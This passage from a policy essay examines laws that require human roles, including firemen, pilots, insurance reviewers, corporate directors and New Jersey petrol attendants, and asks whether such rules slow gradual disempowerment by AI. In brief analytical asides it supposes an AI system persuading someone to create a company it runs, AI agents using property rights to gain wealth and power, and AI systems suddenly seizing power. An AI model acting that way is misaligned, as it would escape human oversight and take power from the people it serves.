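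Scherer's answer seems plausible for a company that a court has to examine, but an LLC may operate for years before anyone sues it. Bayern's method also has a practical drawback, because few people will permanently give away a valuable company when they could keep the profits and let software run it under a human who is manager in name only. The danger is greater if the founder has a reason to disappear, or if an AI system acting on its own persuades somebody to set up the company.

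### Laws against AI personhood

Twelve American states have considered bills to deny AI legal status since 2022, and four have enacted them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota and Utah acted first. Idaho passed its law in response to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature, and the law covered AI almost incidentally. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI and any kind of machine from the meaning of "person" in its statutes. The votes were 93–2 and 26–6, according to FastDemocracy. The sponsors had pointed to companies that appointed robots as chief executives, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

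A bill in the Ohio Legislature would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, and would void any such appointment. A Missouri Senate bill has the same wording. Didonna (2026), in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, reported after a hearing in March that the Missouri bill would also stop AI from owning property and declare it incapable of bearing fault.

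Many sponsors give religious reasons, but some also want to keep people accountable. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The article objects that the laws have no expiry date and apply equally to today's systems and future ones. AI Frontiers adds that legal status might one day help control AI agents, because a court could take money or computing power from an agent that broke the law. But it acknowledges that an agent with property rights could also use them to gain wealth and power at people's expense.

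A ban on AI personhood does little to stop an AI system from gaining power through a company, since the company is already a legal person and can own property. AI Frontiers notes that the enacted laws leave open whether something that isn't a person may run a corporation. The Ohio and Missouri bills go further and would probably prevent an appointment like SKAI's, but they would not stop a human director from approving everything the software proposed.

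### Someone to sue

Requiring a human director gives creditors and regulators a person to question, and a court can ban that person from running companies. The requirement is less effective at securing compensation. Taylor's fee was about a thirtieth of the assets missing from just 12 of his companies. Since 1986, Delaware has let companies exempt their directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. A hired director of an AI-run company might end up as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame but having too little money to compensate anyone.

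It does much less to ensure that a person decides. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, complained on 1 December 2026 that board seats at the fund's portfolio companies had become sinecures, according to the newspaper Ak Zhaiyk. Those boards could have human members and still exercise little control.

Even so, an ordinary board has power over the system itself, which almost nobody in the earlier cases had. Cigna's doctors could at most reject one denial at a time, whereas its directors could have scrapped the software. A board that has followed an AI's advice for ten years can still vote to replace the AI the next day. It can use that power as long as the directors understand the business well enough to run it another way.

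Directors also need a reason to use their legal authority. Shareholders can remove directors who reject profitable advice. When a supplier offered one chief executive an AI product for his board, he replied that he wanted to make his directors "nervous". If competitors let AI run their companies and earn more, human directors may keep their full legal authority but find it too expensive to exercise.

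Like the rules on human review, the requirement that directors be people will probably last because complying costs companies little. Kazakhstan's experience suggests that the requirement can fail even without being repealed. There, the government that was supposed to uphold the law was also the shareholder that appointed SKAI.

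## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Rules that require a person have usually lasted where they cost little to follow, or where their opponents would have to prove that the person is unnecessary. Neither condition ensures that the person decides anything. The table compares the nine cases. Airliners, medicine and liability have two rows each because each involves two roles that fared differently.

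| Role | Kind of rule | In force | Main defenders | How it ended or weakened | What the person kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireman on a diesel locomotive | Union contract and state staffing laws | 1937 to 1964, with some posts left in 1985 | Firemen's union | Arbitration imposed by Congress, then attrition | A job and a small share in decisions |
| Newspaper typesetter in New York | Union contract | For decades, until 1974 | Printers' union | Buy-out with lifetime jobs | A job; the union could also block new machines |
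| Flight engineer | Federal staffing mandate | 1948 to 1965 as a fixed rule | Flight engineers' and pilots' unions | A workload test that simpler cockpits could pass | A job, and decisions on some aircraft |
| Second airline pilot | Federal staffing mandate | Since 1931 | Pilots' unions | Still in force | A job and decisions |
| Freight-train conductor | Federal staffing mandate with exceptions | Since 2024 | Rail unions and the last two administrations | Still in force | A job and decisions |
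| Doctor supervising nurse practitioners | State licensing law | For decades | Doctors' associations | More than half the states dropped it | Fees and few decisions |
| Clinician whose work AI could do | State licensing law | Still in force | Professional associations | Utah exempted some prescription renewals | A job and decisions |
| Reviewer of automated decisions | Privacy, employment and insurance law | Since 1978 in France | Regulators, digital-rights groups and unions | Britain relaxed it; elsewhere many reviews are nominal | Often only a signature |
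| Author or inventor | Copyright and patent law | Since 1790 for copyright | Copyright Office, courts and screenwriters | Still in force, but light editing can satisfy it | Anything from full control to a name on a form |
| Lawyer who signs a filing | Court rules and state law | Since long before generative AI | Courts | California strengthened it | A decision |
| Safety driver in a test car | Testing regulations | 2014 to 2018 in California | Regulators | The state allowed tests without one | A job, with seconds in which to decide |
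| Company director | Company law | Since 2008 in Britain | Regulators and courts | Still in force, but nominees can satisfy it | Power over the system, if they use it |

### Petrol attendants in New Jersey

New Jersey has a much simpler legally required human role. Since 1949, drivers there have not been allowed to pump their own petrol. According to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026), the larger stations asked for the ban after a small competitor used self-service to cut its prices. They cited safety, which was a more reasonable worry with the pumps of the time. About 7,000 attendants now pump petrol in the state for around $16 an hour.

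New Jersey's gas station attendants have almost nothing to decide. The *New Jersey Administrative Code* allows them to fill a vehicle only when its engine is off, and requires them to use approved containers and stop anyone else from pumping. These rules preserve their jobs but give them no influence over what the station charges or how it operates.

The ban was still in force in July 2026, when Deminski (2026), in *More Buc-ee's opening but not in NJ for this very dumb reason*, blamed it for keeping a chain of petrol stations out of the state. A senator had introduced another repeal bill in January (LegiPlex, *New Jersey Senate Bill S1047*, 2026), but it is unlikely to pass. The Assembly's Speaker, Craig Coughlin, has said he does not expect any such bill to reach a vote while he is Speaker, because "thousands and thousands of jobs" would be lost (Lakewood Alerts, *New Jersey Assembly Leader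 Slams Door on Self-Serve Gas Push*).

Oregon had a similar ban from 1951. It allowed self-service in its less populated counties in 2018 and everywhere in August 2023, which left New Jersey as the only state with a ban (Fortune, 2023). *Self‐service bans and gasoline prices* (Melo, 2024) estimated that the 2018 change cut prices in the affected counties by 4.4 cents a gallon, or about $90 a year for a household with three drivers. If New Jersey's drivers would save a similar amount, the ban costs each of them about $30 a year, while a full-time attendant earns about $33,000.

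Few drivers are likely to campaign over $30. In 2022 polls, 73% of residents preferred an attendant, though 70% would have pumped their own petrol to save 15 cents a gallon, according to Michigan Public's *Amid high gas prices, N.J. weighs lifting its self-service gas ban* (2022). Melo's estimate of the saving is less than a third of that amount.

### What decides how long a rule lasts

An organised group that gains from a rule can strike, lobby and go to court for it. The pilots' and rail unions have done this well, and the Eleventh Circuit noted that sixteen states filed a brief supporting the freight-crew rule. But the firemen, who could stop the country's trains, still lost because the threat of a national strike led Congress to intervene. The flight engineers were organised too, but the pilots' union took over their cockpit seats.

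New Jersey's attendants have kept their jobs without much organisation. The state's union federation, the New Jersey State AFL-CIO, defends the ban while acknowledging that "few to none" of the attendants belong to a union. The station owners' association once opposed repeal, but changed its mind because its members found it hard to hire attendants, as CSP Daily News reported. It later led a campaign in which stations cut their prices to show drivers what self-service might save them, according to WHYY's *Some N.J. gas stations lower price to demonstrate self-serve savings*. The ban survived anyway. Organisation may matter more for the terms on which a rule ends, since the firemen's jobs were cut through attrition and the printers were given jobs for life.

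It also helps if the cost is spread thinly, as it is among New Jersey's drivers, but this cannot be enough by itself. In 1968 only 27 states allowed self-service petrol, and by 1977 all but New Jersey and Oregon did. The other 21 states dropped their bans even though the cost per driver was presumably small there too. An oil crisis during those years made drivers more attentive to prices.

A rule can also survive when its cost falls on a small group. Airlines have paid a full wage for every second pilot for over ninety years. Because their competitors must do the same, they can recover some of the money through fares. Newspapers put up with bogus typesetting for a similar reason. Equal treatment reduces opposition but doesn't eliminate it. The railways all had to carry firemen, and they spent almost thirty years getting rid of them. Opposition is weakest where compliance is cheap, as it is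 for insurers that need only a doctor's signature.

Many of these rules have a safety justification that the public readily accepts. Nearly all the public comments on the freight-crew rule, for example, supported it. Yet copyright law has required human authors since 1790 without any safety reason, and California began to allow test cars without safety drivers in the same year that Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg. In New Jersey, the official reasons for the ban on self-service petrol include fire, fumes and crime, but its most powerful defender now cites jobs.

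Safety arguments matter mainly because they determine who has to prove what, as with the firemen. New Jersey Legislature's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023) contains a 1989 finding that there was "no conclusive evidence" that self-service brought a sustained cut in prices, which puts the burden of proof on critics of the ban on self-service petrol. Melo has since provided evidence of a cut in Oregon, but the ban stays in force until it is repealed, and the Speaker can refuse to hold a vote.

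The last explanation is that a rule lasts if nobody outside its reach can compete with the people it protects. European railways run freight trains with one person, but they can't compete for freight within the United States. New York's printers were not shielded from outside competition, and their higher wages contributed to the closure of a newspaper. The copyright rule requiring human authorship doesn't fit this explanation, because it has survived despite large amounts of machine-made music. Outside competitors, including foreign ones, can make a rule less valuable without causing its repeal.

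The best predictor of whether a required human role lasts may be whether ending it takes a vote. The flight engineer's job depended on a workload test, so manufacturers could eliminate it through aircraft design. Companies removed safety drivers when they met the conditions for a different permit. But occupational licences stay in force until a legislature acts. *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015) found very few licences that states had abolished. The Cato Institute gives the paper's count as eight repeals by state legislatures, including those for watchmakers in Minnesota and egg candlers, who check eggs against a light, in Colorado. Neither group is known for its political power, so most licences probably survive because nobody gains enough from repealing them.

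Even this has exceptions. More than half the states voted to loosen doctors' supervision of nurse practitioners, and 21 states abandoned their bans on self-service petrol. In both cases, somebody stood to gain directly from the change, because nurse practitioners could stop paying doctors for signatures and petrol stations could employ fewer people.

### What keeps a role meaningful

Time is the easiest condition to check. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of military officers who took as little as 20 seconds to approve a target suggested by a machine, and used that time mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. That is nearly seventeen times as long as Cigna's doctors took, but it leaves no time to examine how the machine chose the target.

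If there are too many cases, requiring approval of each one may make oversight worse. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who monitors a system and can step in may oversee it better than one who confirms every output with little scrutiny. A law could therefore require that reviewers check a sample carefully and have the power to stop the system. This would not protect a patient whose denial was not in the sample, so it is better suited to finding faults in a machine than to giving each person a hearing.

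Reviewers also need evidence that does not come from the machine. The freight conductor can see the track, and a lawyer can look up a case. But this evidence is not enough if they see the machine's answer first. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians checked scans for torn knee ligaments. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, even though they could examine the scans themselves.

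One remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Both *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommend this. The reviewer then has to do the whole task, which removes much of the saving from automation, so a regulator might reserve the remedy for serious decisions or a random sample.

Reviewers who disagree with a machine need protection as well as the right to override it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes a reviewer's authority to step in from their willingness to do so, and lists delay and damage to reputation among the drawbacks of stepping in. Polish job-centre clerks had the authority, but some reportedly worried about how their supervisors would react. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases where the machine is known to be wrong, and ensuring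 that overrides do not harm their careers when managers measure speed. A company could provide the training through a course, but protecting careers would require it to change how it judges its staff.

Without measurement, an employer can neglect all of these conditions without anyone noticing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes planting errors and also comparing how often reviewers override a machine with how often it errs, because a person who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing it. The paper also recommends practicing the procedure for stopping the system in timed drills, like fire drills.

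### Why a lasting rule may preserve little

Meaningful work is neither necessary nor sufficient for a role to last. The second pilot has kept a seat and still makes real decisions. Petrol attendants have kept their jobs but make almost no decisions. Flight engineers on the Constellation lost their jobs even though they had real work to do.

Legislatures often keep the human role but weaken its duties. California's bills on dismissals (SB 947), legal filings (SB 574) and critical infrastructure (SB 1011) all lost provisions that would have made the human check more rigorous, but each still gave a person a role. Employers probably object less to having a person in the role than to paying for the hours that person would need.

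The groups that defend jobs don't always resist when those jobs lose their substance. Printers fought for years to keep setting type that nobody would print. The pilots' union secured a fourth seat with no meaningful duties, and doctors' associations defended supervision that many doctors barely carried out.

But protecting jobs does not always conflict with preserving human judgement. Khan notes that unions and professional associations have often backed bills giving workers the right to reject or change a machine's output. The original version of one such bill in New York would have let media workers approve, change or refuse anything AI generated for the newsroom. Workers who use a system every day may notice its faults first, and they have reason to want control over it because they could be blamed for its mistakes.

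In court, the strongest challenges to nominal review have come from the people subject to automated decisions. Uber's drivers forced the company to show what its risk team did, and patients are trying to do the same to Cigna. They want real review because they suffer without it. But they are scattered, and many will never know that a machine was involved, so a law that relies on them must also give them access to records.

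The roles of second pilot and lawyer have lasted a long time and are fairly meaningful. Pilots and lawyers can both suffer from a mistake they fail to catch, and outsiders can see some of the worst mistakes, such as a crash or a citation to an invented case. Neither condition holds for most insurance reviewers, though two examples are too few to establish a pattern.

### How far the cases generalise

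People remember these disputes because strikes, commissions and lawsuits left records. A rule that ends without opposition leaves very little record. Few people have heard of the egg candlers' licence, for example. The cases therefore include too many rules with organised defenders and costs worth fighting over, so we can't tell from them how much either factor usually matters. New Jersey's ban is even less representative, because at least 21 similar bans disappeared.

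Most of the cases are also American. The United States has 50 state legislatures, powerful courts and a history of unions writing detailed staffing rules into contracts. Both supporters and opponents of a rule therefore have many places where they can win, and a rule abolished in one state may survive in the next. Countries with a single legislature or less litigation may abolish rules faster, or keep them with less argument. Relying on American cases can also make a rule seem unusual when it is common elsewhere. Melo points out that most of the world's population lives in countries that ban self-service petrol.

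These biases make it impossible to estimate how long a typical human-role rule lasts, or to rank the reasons firmly. They affect some other conclusions less. The New Jersey example is enough to prove that a rule can last for decades without preserving a decision. The findings about time, evidence and automation bias come partly from experiments, which do not depend on which disputes became famous. Thornton and Timmons searched for repeals instead of starting from well-known fights, so their finding that states rarely abolish licences is also more secure, at least for the United States before 2015. It may not hold once a machine can do the licensed work cheaply, because somebody would then gain much more from repeal.

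### A checklist for drafting or judging a rule

1. Decide whether the rule should preserve a job, a decision or power over the system, and check for that. A law that asks only whether somebody did the work will accept bogus type.
2. Settle who must prove what before anyone can remove the person. Flight engineers had to be shown necessary, whereas the second pilot stays until somebody shows that one is enough.
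3. If the rule allows exceptions for good automation, fix the comparison. A one-person freight train with new safety equipment should have to match a two-person train with the same equipment.
4. Limit the number of cases per hour, or require fewer reviews and do them properly. Cigna's doctors could not have read 300,000 files in the time they spent.
5. Require evidence from outside the machine. A reviewer who sees only the scanner log cannot discover that the warehouse packer's scanner was broken.
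6. Protect reviewers who disagree, including from performance targets. The Polish clerks could change the software's result and almost never did.
7. Plant errors and record how many the reviewers catch. Override rates alone could not tell a regulator whether an insurer's doctors were reading the files.
8. Put duties on whoever can change the system. Uber could have made its test car safer in ways that its safety driver could not.
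9. Provide for the people who will hold the role next. The printers' lifetime guarantees covered only existing workers, and the firemen's posts disappeared as their holders left.
10. Look for substitutes that the rule doesn't cover. Illinois's ban on AI therapy does not stop people from confiding in ordinary chatbots.

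## Would many such rules together slow the loss of control?

Many laws requiring human roles would together probably slow gradual disempowerment for some years, mainly in work that cannot move abroad, but they would not stop it. A required human step limits how much faster or cheaper AI can make a process. As AI improves, that step accounts for nearly all the remaining time and cost, so it becomes the obvious step to remove. The value of the delay depends on how people use it.

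Today's rules do not cover most work. Rinehart estimates that about a fifth of jobs require formal certification, and software may do much of the work even in those. Custom protects some other jobs. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) distinguishes roles that the law reserves for a person, such as the engineer who stamps structural plans, from roles in which people merely expect one, such as the teacher who leads a class discussion. Such expectations need no enforcement, but they may fade as people get used to machines, without anyone having to repeal a law.

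A few rules covering steps that much other work depends on could slow more activity than many scattered ones. Requiring an engineer's stamp on every large building would limit an AI-run construction firm even if software did everything else. Requiring a staffed checkout in a grocery store would slow nothing outside the store.

### The stopgap argument

Kulveit and colleagues include limits on AI among their possible remedies, but regard them mostly as stopgaps. Requiring people in a process means losing whatever the machine would have added, and the greater that loss, the stronger the reason to evade the rule. Countries that don't adopt the rule also gain an advantage over those that do.

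The history of the railways fits the first part of this argument. The railways accepted the firemen's contract when they had few diesels, and set out to end it once diesels had replaced most steam engines and made the contract expensive. AI could make a cheap rule expensive much faster than diesels did.

### What a human step does to speed

Suppose an insurer needs 100 hours of work to settle a complicated claim, and the law reserves five of those hours for a person. If AI does the other 95 hours of work 100 times faster, that part takes 57 minutes. The claim now takes 5.95 hours, about 17 times faster than before, and the person's work takes up 84% of that time. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make the process more than 20 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

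| Speed of the AI | Hours per claim with the human step | Human share of the time | Hours per claim if AI does everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 100 | 5% | 100 |
| 10 times faster | 14.5 | 34% | 10 |
| 100 times faster | 5.95 | 84% | 1 |
| 1,000 times faster | 5.1 | 98% | 0.1 |

The rule therefore slows change a good deal, but the process still runs 17 times faster than before. The time the insurer could save by removing the person hardly grows, from 4.5 hours to just under five, and a customer who used to wait weeks may not mind the wait that remains.

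The delay matters much more when each round of work builds on the last, as in designing a chip. If a round took as long as the insurance claim, a company with the human step could complete 168 rounds in 1,000 hours, while a rival without it could complete 1,000. Hiring more reviewers would let the company run more projects at once but would not speed up any of them.

A company can also avoid most of the limit without changing the law. If the insurer cuts the person's five hours to 30 minutes, the claim takes 1.45 hours and the process is 69 times faster than it originally was. Rubber-stamping removes the delay as well as the judgement, so a rule can work as a brake only if it makes the person spend real time on the case.

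AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, make this harder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that a person cannot approve every action such an agent takes. Legislators would have to pick a few points where the agent must stop for approval, so the human share of the work would shrink. If the law reserved 1% of the insurer's process for people instead of 5%, the same AI would make the process about 50 times faster.

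### What a human step does to cost

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI has fallen about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for the research group Epoch AI). Suppose AI does $10 worth of work on a case and a person charges $50 to sign it off, for a total of $60. At that rate, a year later the AI's part costs 77 cents and the total is $50.77. The AI's part has become 92% cheaper but the whole service only 15% cheaper, and the sign-off now makes up more than 98% of the cost.

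The 13-fold figure is an average. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest just after AI first reaches a given level of performance, and that two years later they fall about 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. The exact rate makes little difference here, because even if prices fell only threefold a year, the sign-off would account for 94% of the cost after a year.

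Removing the sign-off saves the company $50 a case in both years, but cheaper AI increases the number of people who would buy the service without the sign-off. Many people might pay a dollar for a letter to their landlord or a second opinion on a scan, and few would pay $51. New Jersey's drivers tolerate a ban that costs each of them perhaps $30 a year, but they might tolerate it less if it made petrol 66 times as expensive as it was across the state line.

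### Competition between countries

A country can keep a rule more easily when the work it covers cannot move abroad. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) reports that legal commentators think India's traffic law effectively rules out fully driverless vehicles, because it is written for vehicles with a driver in control. A passenger in Delhi cannot import a taxi ride, so foreign robotaxis do not threaten Indian drivers while the law stands. India also allows only a chartered accountant to certify a company's financial statements, even if AI drafted them. A company cannot avoid this by moving the software abroad, because the requirement applies to the audit.

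Software, films and drug designs are different because a company can make them in one country and sell them in another. A rule about how they are made mostly encourages the company to make them elsewhere. Workers in the country with the rule then lose the jobs it was supposed to protect.

War puts the most pressure on these rules. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interviewee working on defence surveillance said that national law requires a person to be responsible for lethal decisions. The interviewee thought the law, rather than the technology, prevented more automation, and expected the legal framework to change rapidly in an active conflict. This is one person's prediction, but it is easy to believe, because a government that is losing a war will not want to keep a weapon slow so that people stay involved.

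Countries could all adopt the same rule, so that none is at a disadvantage for keeping it. American and European regulators both still require two pilots in airliners, so neither side's airlines can undercut the other's by flying with one. But governments would have to be able to check one another's compliance. It is easier to check that a person is present than that they are using their judgement, so international agreements will tend to keep people present without ensuring that they decide anything.

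### What the delay could buy

The best argument for these rules is that people could use the extra time to build something more durable. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that people need much better ways to forecast, govern and coordinate before they lose power in practice. Those reforms are easier to win while employers and governments still need people, because workers who still have jobs can strike, vote as a group and refuse orders.

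*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues for "deliberate inefficiency", in which the law reserves some important decisions for people even if machines would decide better. Sahoo's reason is that people lose the ability to deliberate if they never use it. In the paper's simulation, human institutions pass the point of no return in 15 to 20 years without safeguards and in 25 to 35 years with them.

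The simulation did not test human-role rules. Its safeguards were ways to contest decisions and to guarantee attention to high-impact problems. Its results also depend on Sahoo's assumptions, since nobody has data on a whole society losing control. But it does illustrate how a measure that only delays the outcome can still be valuable, because ten more years would give Americans five more congressional elections in which to do something better.

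Whether the rules preserve useful skills depends on the job. *Who's in Charge?* points out that people who have GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars have not become less powerful in any sense that matters. The skills most worth keeping are those people would need to notice that a system was going wrong and to manage without it. A rule requiring engineers who can restart a power grid by hand would preserve such a skill, but one requiring petrol attendants would not.

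Legislatures might also waste the time these rules give them. Britain's ban on corporate directors and the EU's human-oversight duties have both been delayed. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* adds that in February 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI, and that nothing has replaced it. If governments take a decade to act, a rule that delays automation by three years will not help much.

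### What the rules would cost

The people who lose most from a required human step may be those who cannot afford it. If the requirement raises the price of medical advice from $1 to $51, someone who can afford only the lower price gets no advice or asks a general-purpose chatbot that the rule does not cover. Where the machine is also more accurate than the doctor, even patients who can pay may get worse care.

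Rules could also falsely reassure voters, who have less reason to demand anything else if they believe that a person is checking. Duvenaud expects politicians to keep promising human oversight, but he expects competition to keep them from delivering it, so that "those policies are just not going to be implemented". Even if a law did pass, the human role it required might be only nominal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls friction "a must" when an organisation introduces AI, but warns that automation bias can make a human reviewer useless as a safeguard.

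Finally, the rules give power to particular people, so they could keep power in human hands but concentrate it among fewer people. If AI took over most other work, licensed doctors, accountants and engineers would be among the few workers who could still stop anything by refusing to cooperate. They might use that power for everyone's benefit, or to raise their fees, as some doctors did when they charged nurse practitioners for supervision they barely provided.

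### Lawmakers who rely on AI

All rules that require human roles depend on legislators, who may come to rely on AI themselves. *Who's in Charge?* mentions that members of Britain's House of Commons already appear to use AI to help write speeches. Duvenaud thinks politicians will gradually become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT. He thinks this is not necessarily bad in the short run, because good politicians already depend on advisers and AI may help them represent voters better.

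Suppose a legislator asks an AI system whether to keep the $50 sign-off. The system, which has no hidden motive, correctly reports that the rule makes the service 66 times more expensive and catches few errors, so the legislator votes for repeal. The analysis could easily omit the benefit of keeping people involved, which is hard to measure and may not appear for decades. A legislature could repeal a hundred such rules, each for a sensible reason, without ever voting on whether people should keep their influence.

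This is a reason to concentrate on roles that protect people's ability to change course later. Soldiers, police officers and tax officials can refuse unlawful orders, and the engineers who run a data centre can shut it down. Requiring people in those roles would do more to preserve human control than requiring the same number of cashiers. Limiting the rules to those roles might also make them easier to defend, because governments would have to exempt less of the economy from automation. But a government that wanted obedience would most like to replace people in these same roles.

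### Critics of the argument and its remedies

Some researchers who take AI risk seriously doubt that gradual disempowerment would go as far as Kulveit and colleagues fear. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt considers it quite plausible that a small group of people would gain most of the power, but doubts that all humans would lose it. He worries more about AI systems that pursue their own goals. A law requiring doctors to sign prescriptions would make no difference if such a system suddenly seized power.

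Greenblatt also doubts a popular remedy: making people working with AI more productive so that they stay competitive with AI alone. Companies already have huge incentives to do this, and he suspects that faster progress would not prolong the period in which people add value. Human-role rules don't have this weakness because they keep people in their positions even when those people add nothing, which also makes the rules expensive.

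In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the problem is real but knows of no good proposed solution. On this view, a stopgap is the best measure currently available, so it is more attractive than it would be if a real solution existed.

The evidence so far does not settle who is right. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude and found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in 1,000. Less severe problems seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the reasons are unclear. Users also gave higher ratings than usual to conversations that risked disempowering them, so they may not resist a loss of influence. But private conversations are weak evidence about who controls a government or a company.

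Figures on how many people use AI do not measure human control either. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that programmers who have AI write all their code have not necessarily lost any important power. Without a better measure, a government could not easily tell whether its rules requiring human roles were working.

### Taxes, ownership and AI delegates

A tax on AI would avoid the delay that a human step causes. If the government replaced the $50 sign-off with a $5 tax, the service would cost $5.77 instead of $50.77, and the government could distribute the revenue. But nobody would look at the case or be able to refuse it.

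A state that relied on this tax might also become able to ignore its citizens, as some oil states can. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI models, acknowledges this danger and argues that governments must pass such a tax early, while they still have reasons to look after their citizens. An early law would help, but a later government could still change the tax or keep the money.

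Wider ownership would give people an income from AI without work, as savings do for retired people. Duvenaud doubts that ownership would protect them forever. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the best political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to others. He admits he has no conclusive argument for why human owners would lose even a small share of the income. Shareholders today usually receive the profits of companies they barely understand. Shares also carry votes, unlike the printers' lifetime pay. Ownership may protect people's incomes quite well, but it protects their influence only if they use those votes and managers obey them.

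Greenblatt prefers to give everyone an AI delegate, a system that advises them and acts in their interests. It could warn shareholders that they were losing control of a company, or voters that their government was becoming less accountable to them. He would also require AI companies to let outsiders customise their models, so that providers could compete to serve users faithfully.

Kulveit replies in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that delegates would help somewhat, but that companies and states would have them too. A person with a cheap model would face a corporation that could afford a much better one. Today a clever individual can sometimes outwit a large company, because the company also relies on human thinking. Corporate AI systems could also share information and plans easily, while millions of personal delegates would have to coordinate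 on behalf of people who want different things. Kulveit concludes that people would still need something like a state that works to keep its citizens powerful.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post raised the more basic problem that even a brilliant delegate has nothing to bargain with if robots have made the worker's labour worthless. A human-role rule could give the worker some bargaining power. For example, a nurse could withhold approval that the hospital legally needs, and a good delegate could help her decide when to do so and find other nurses willing to join her.
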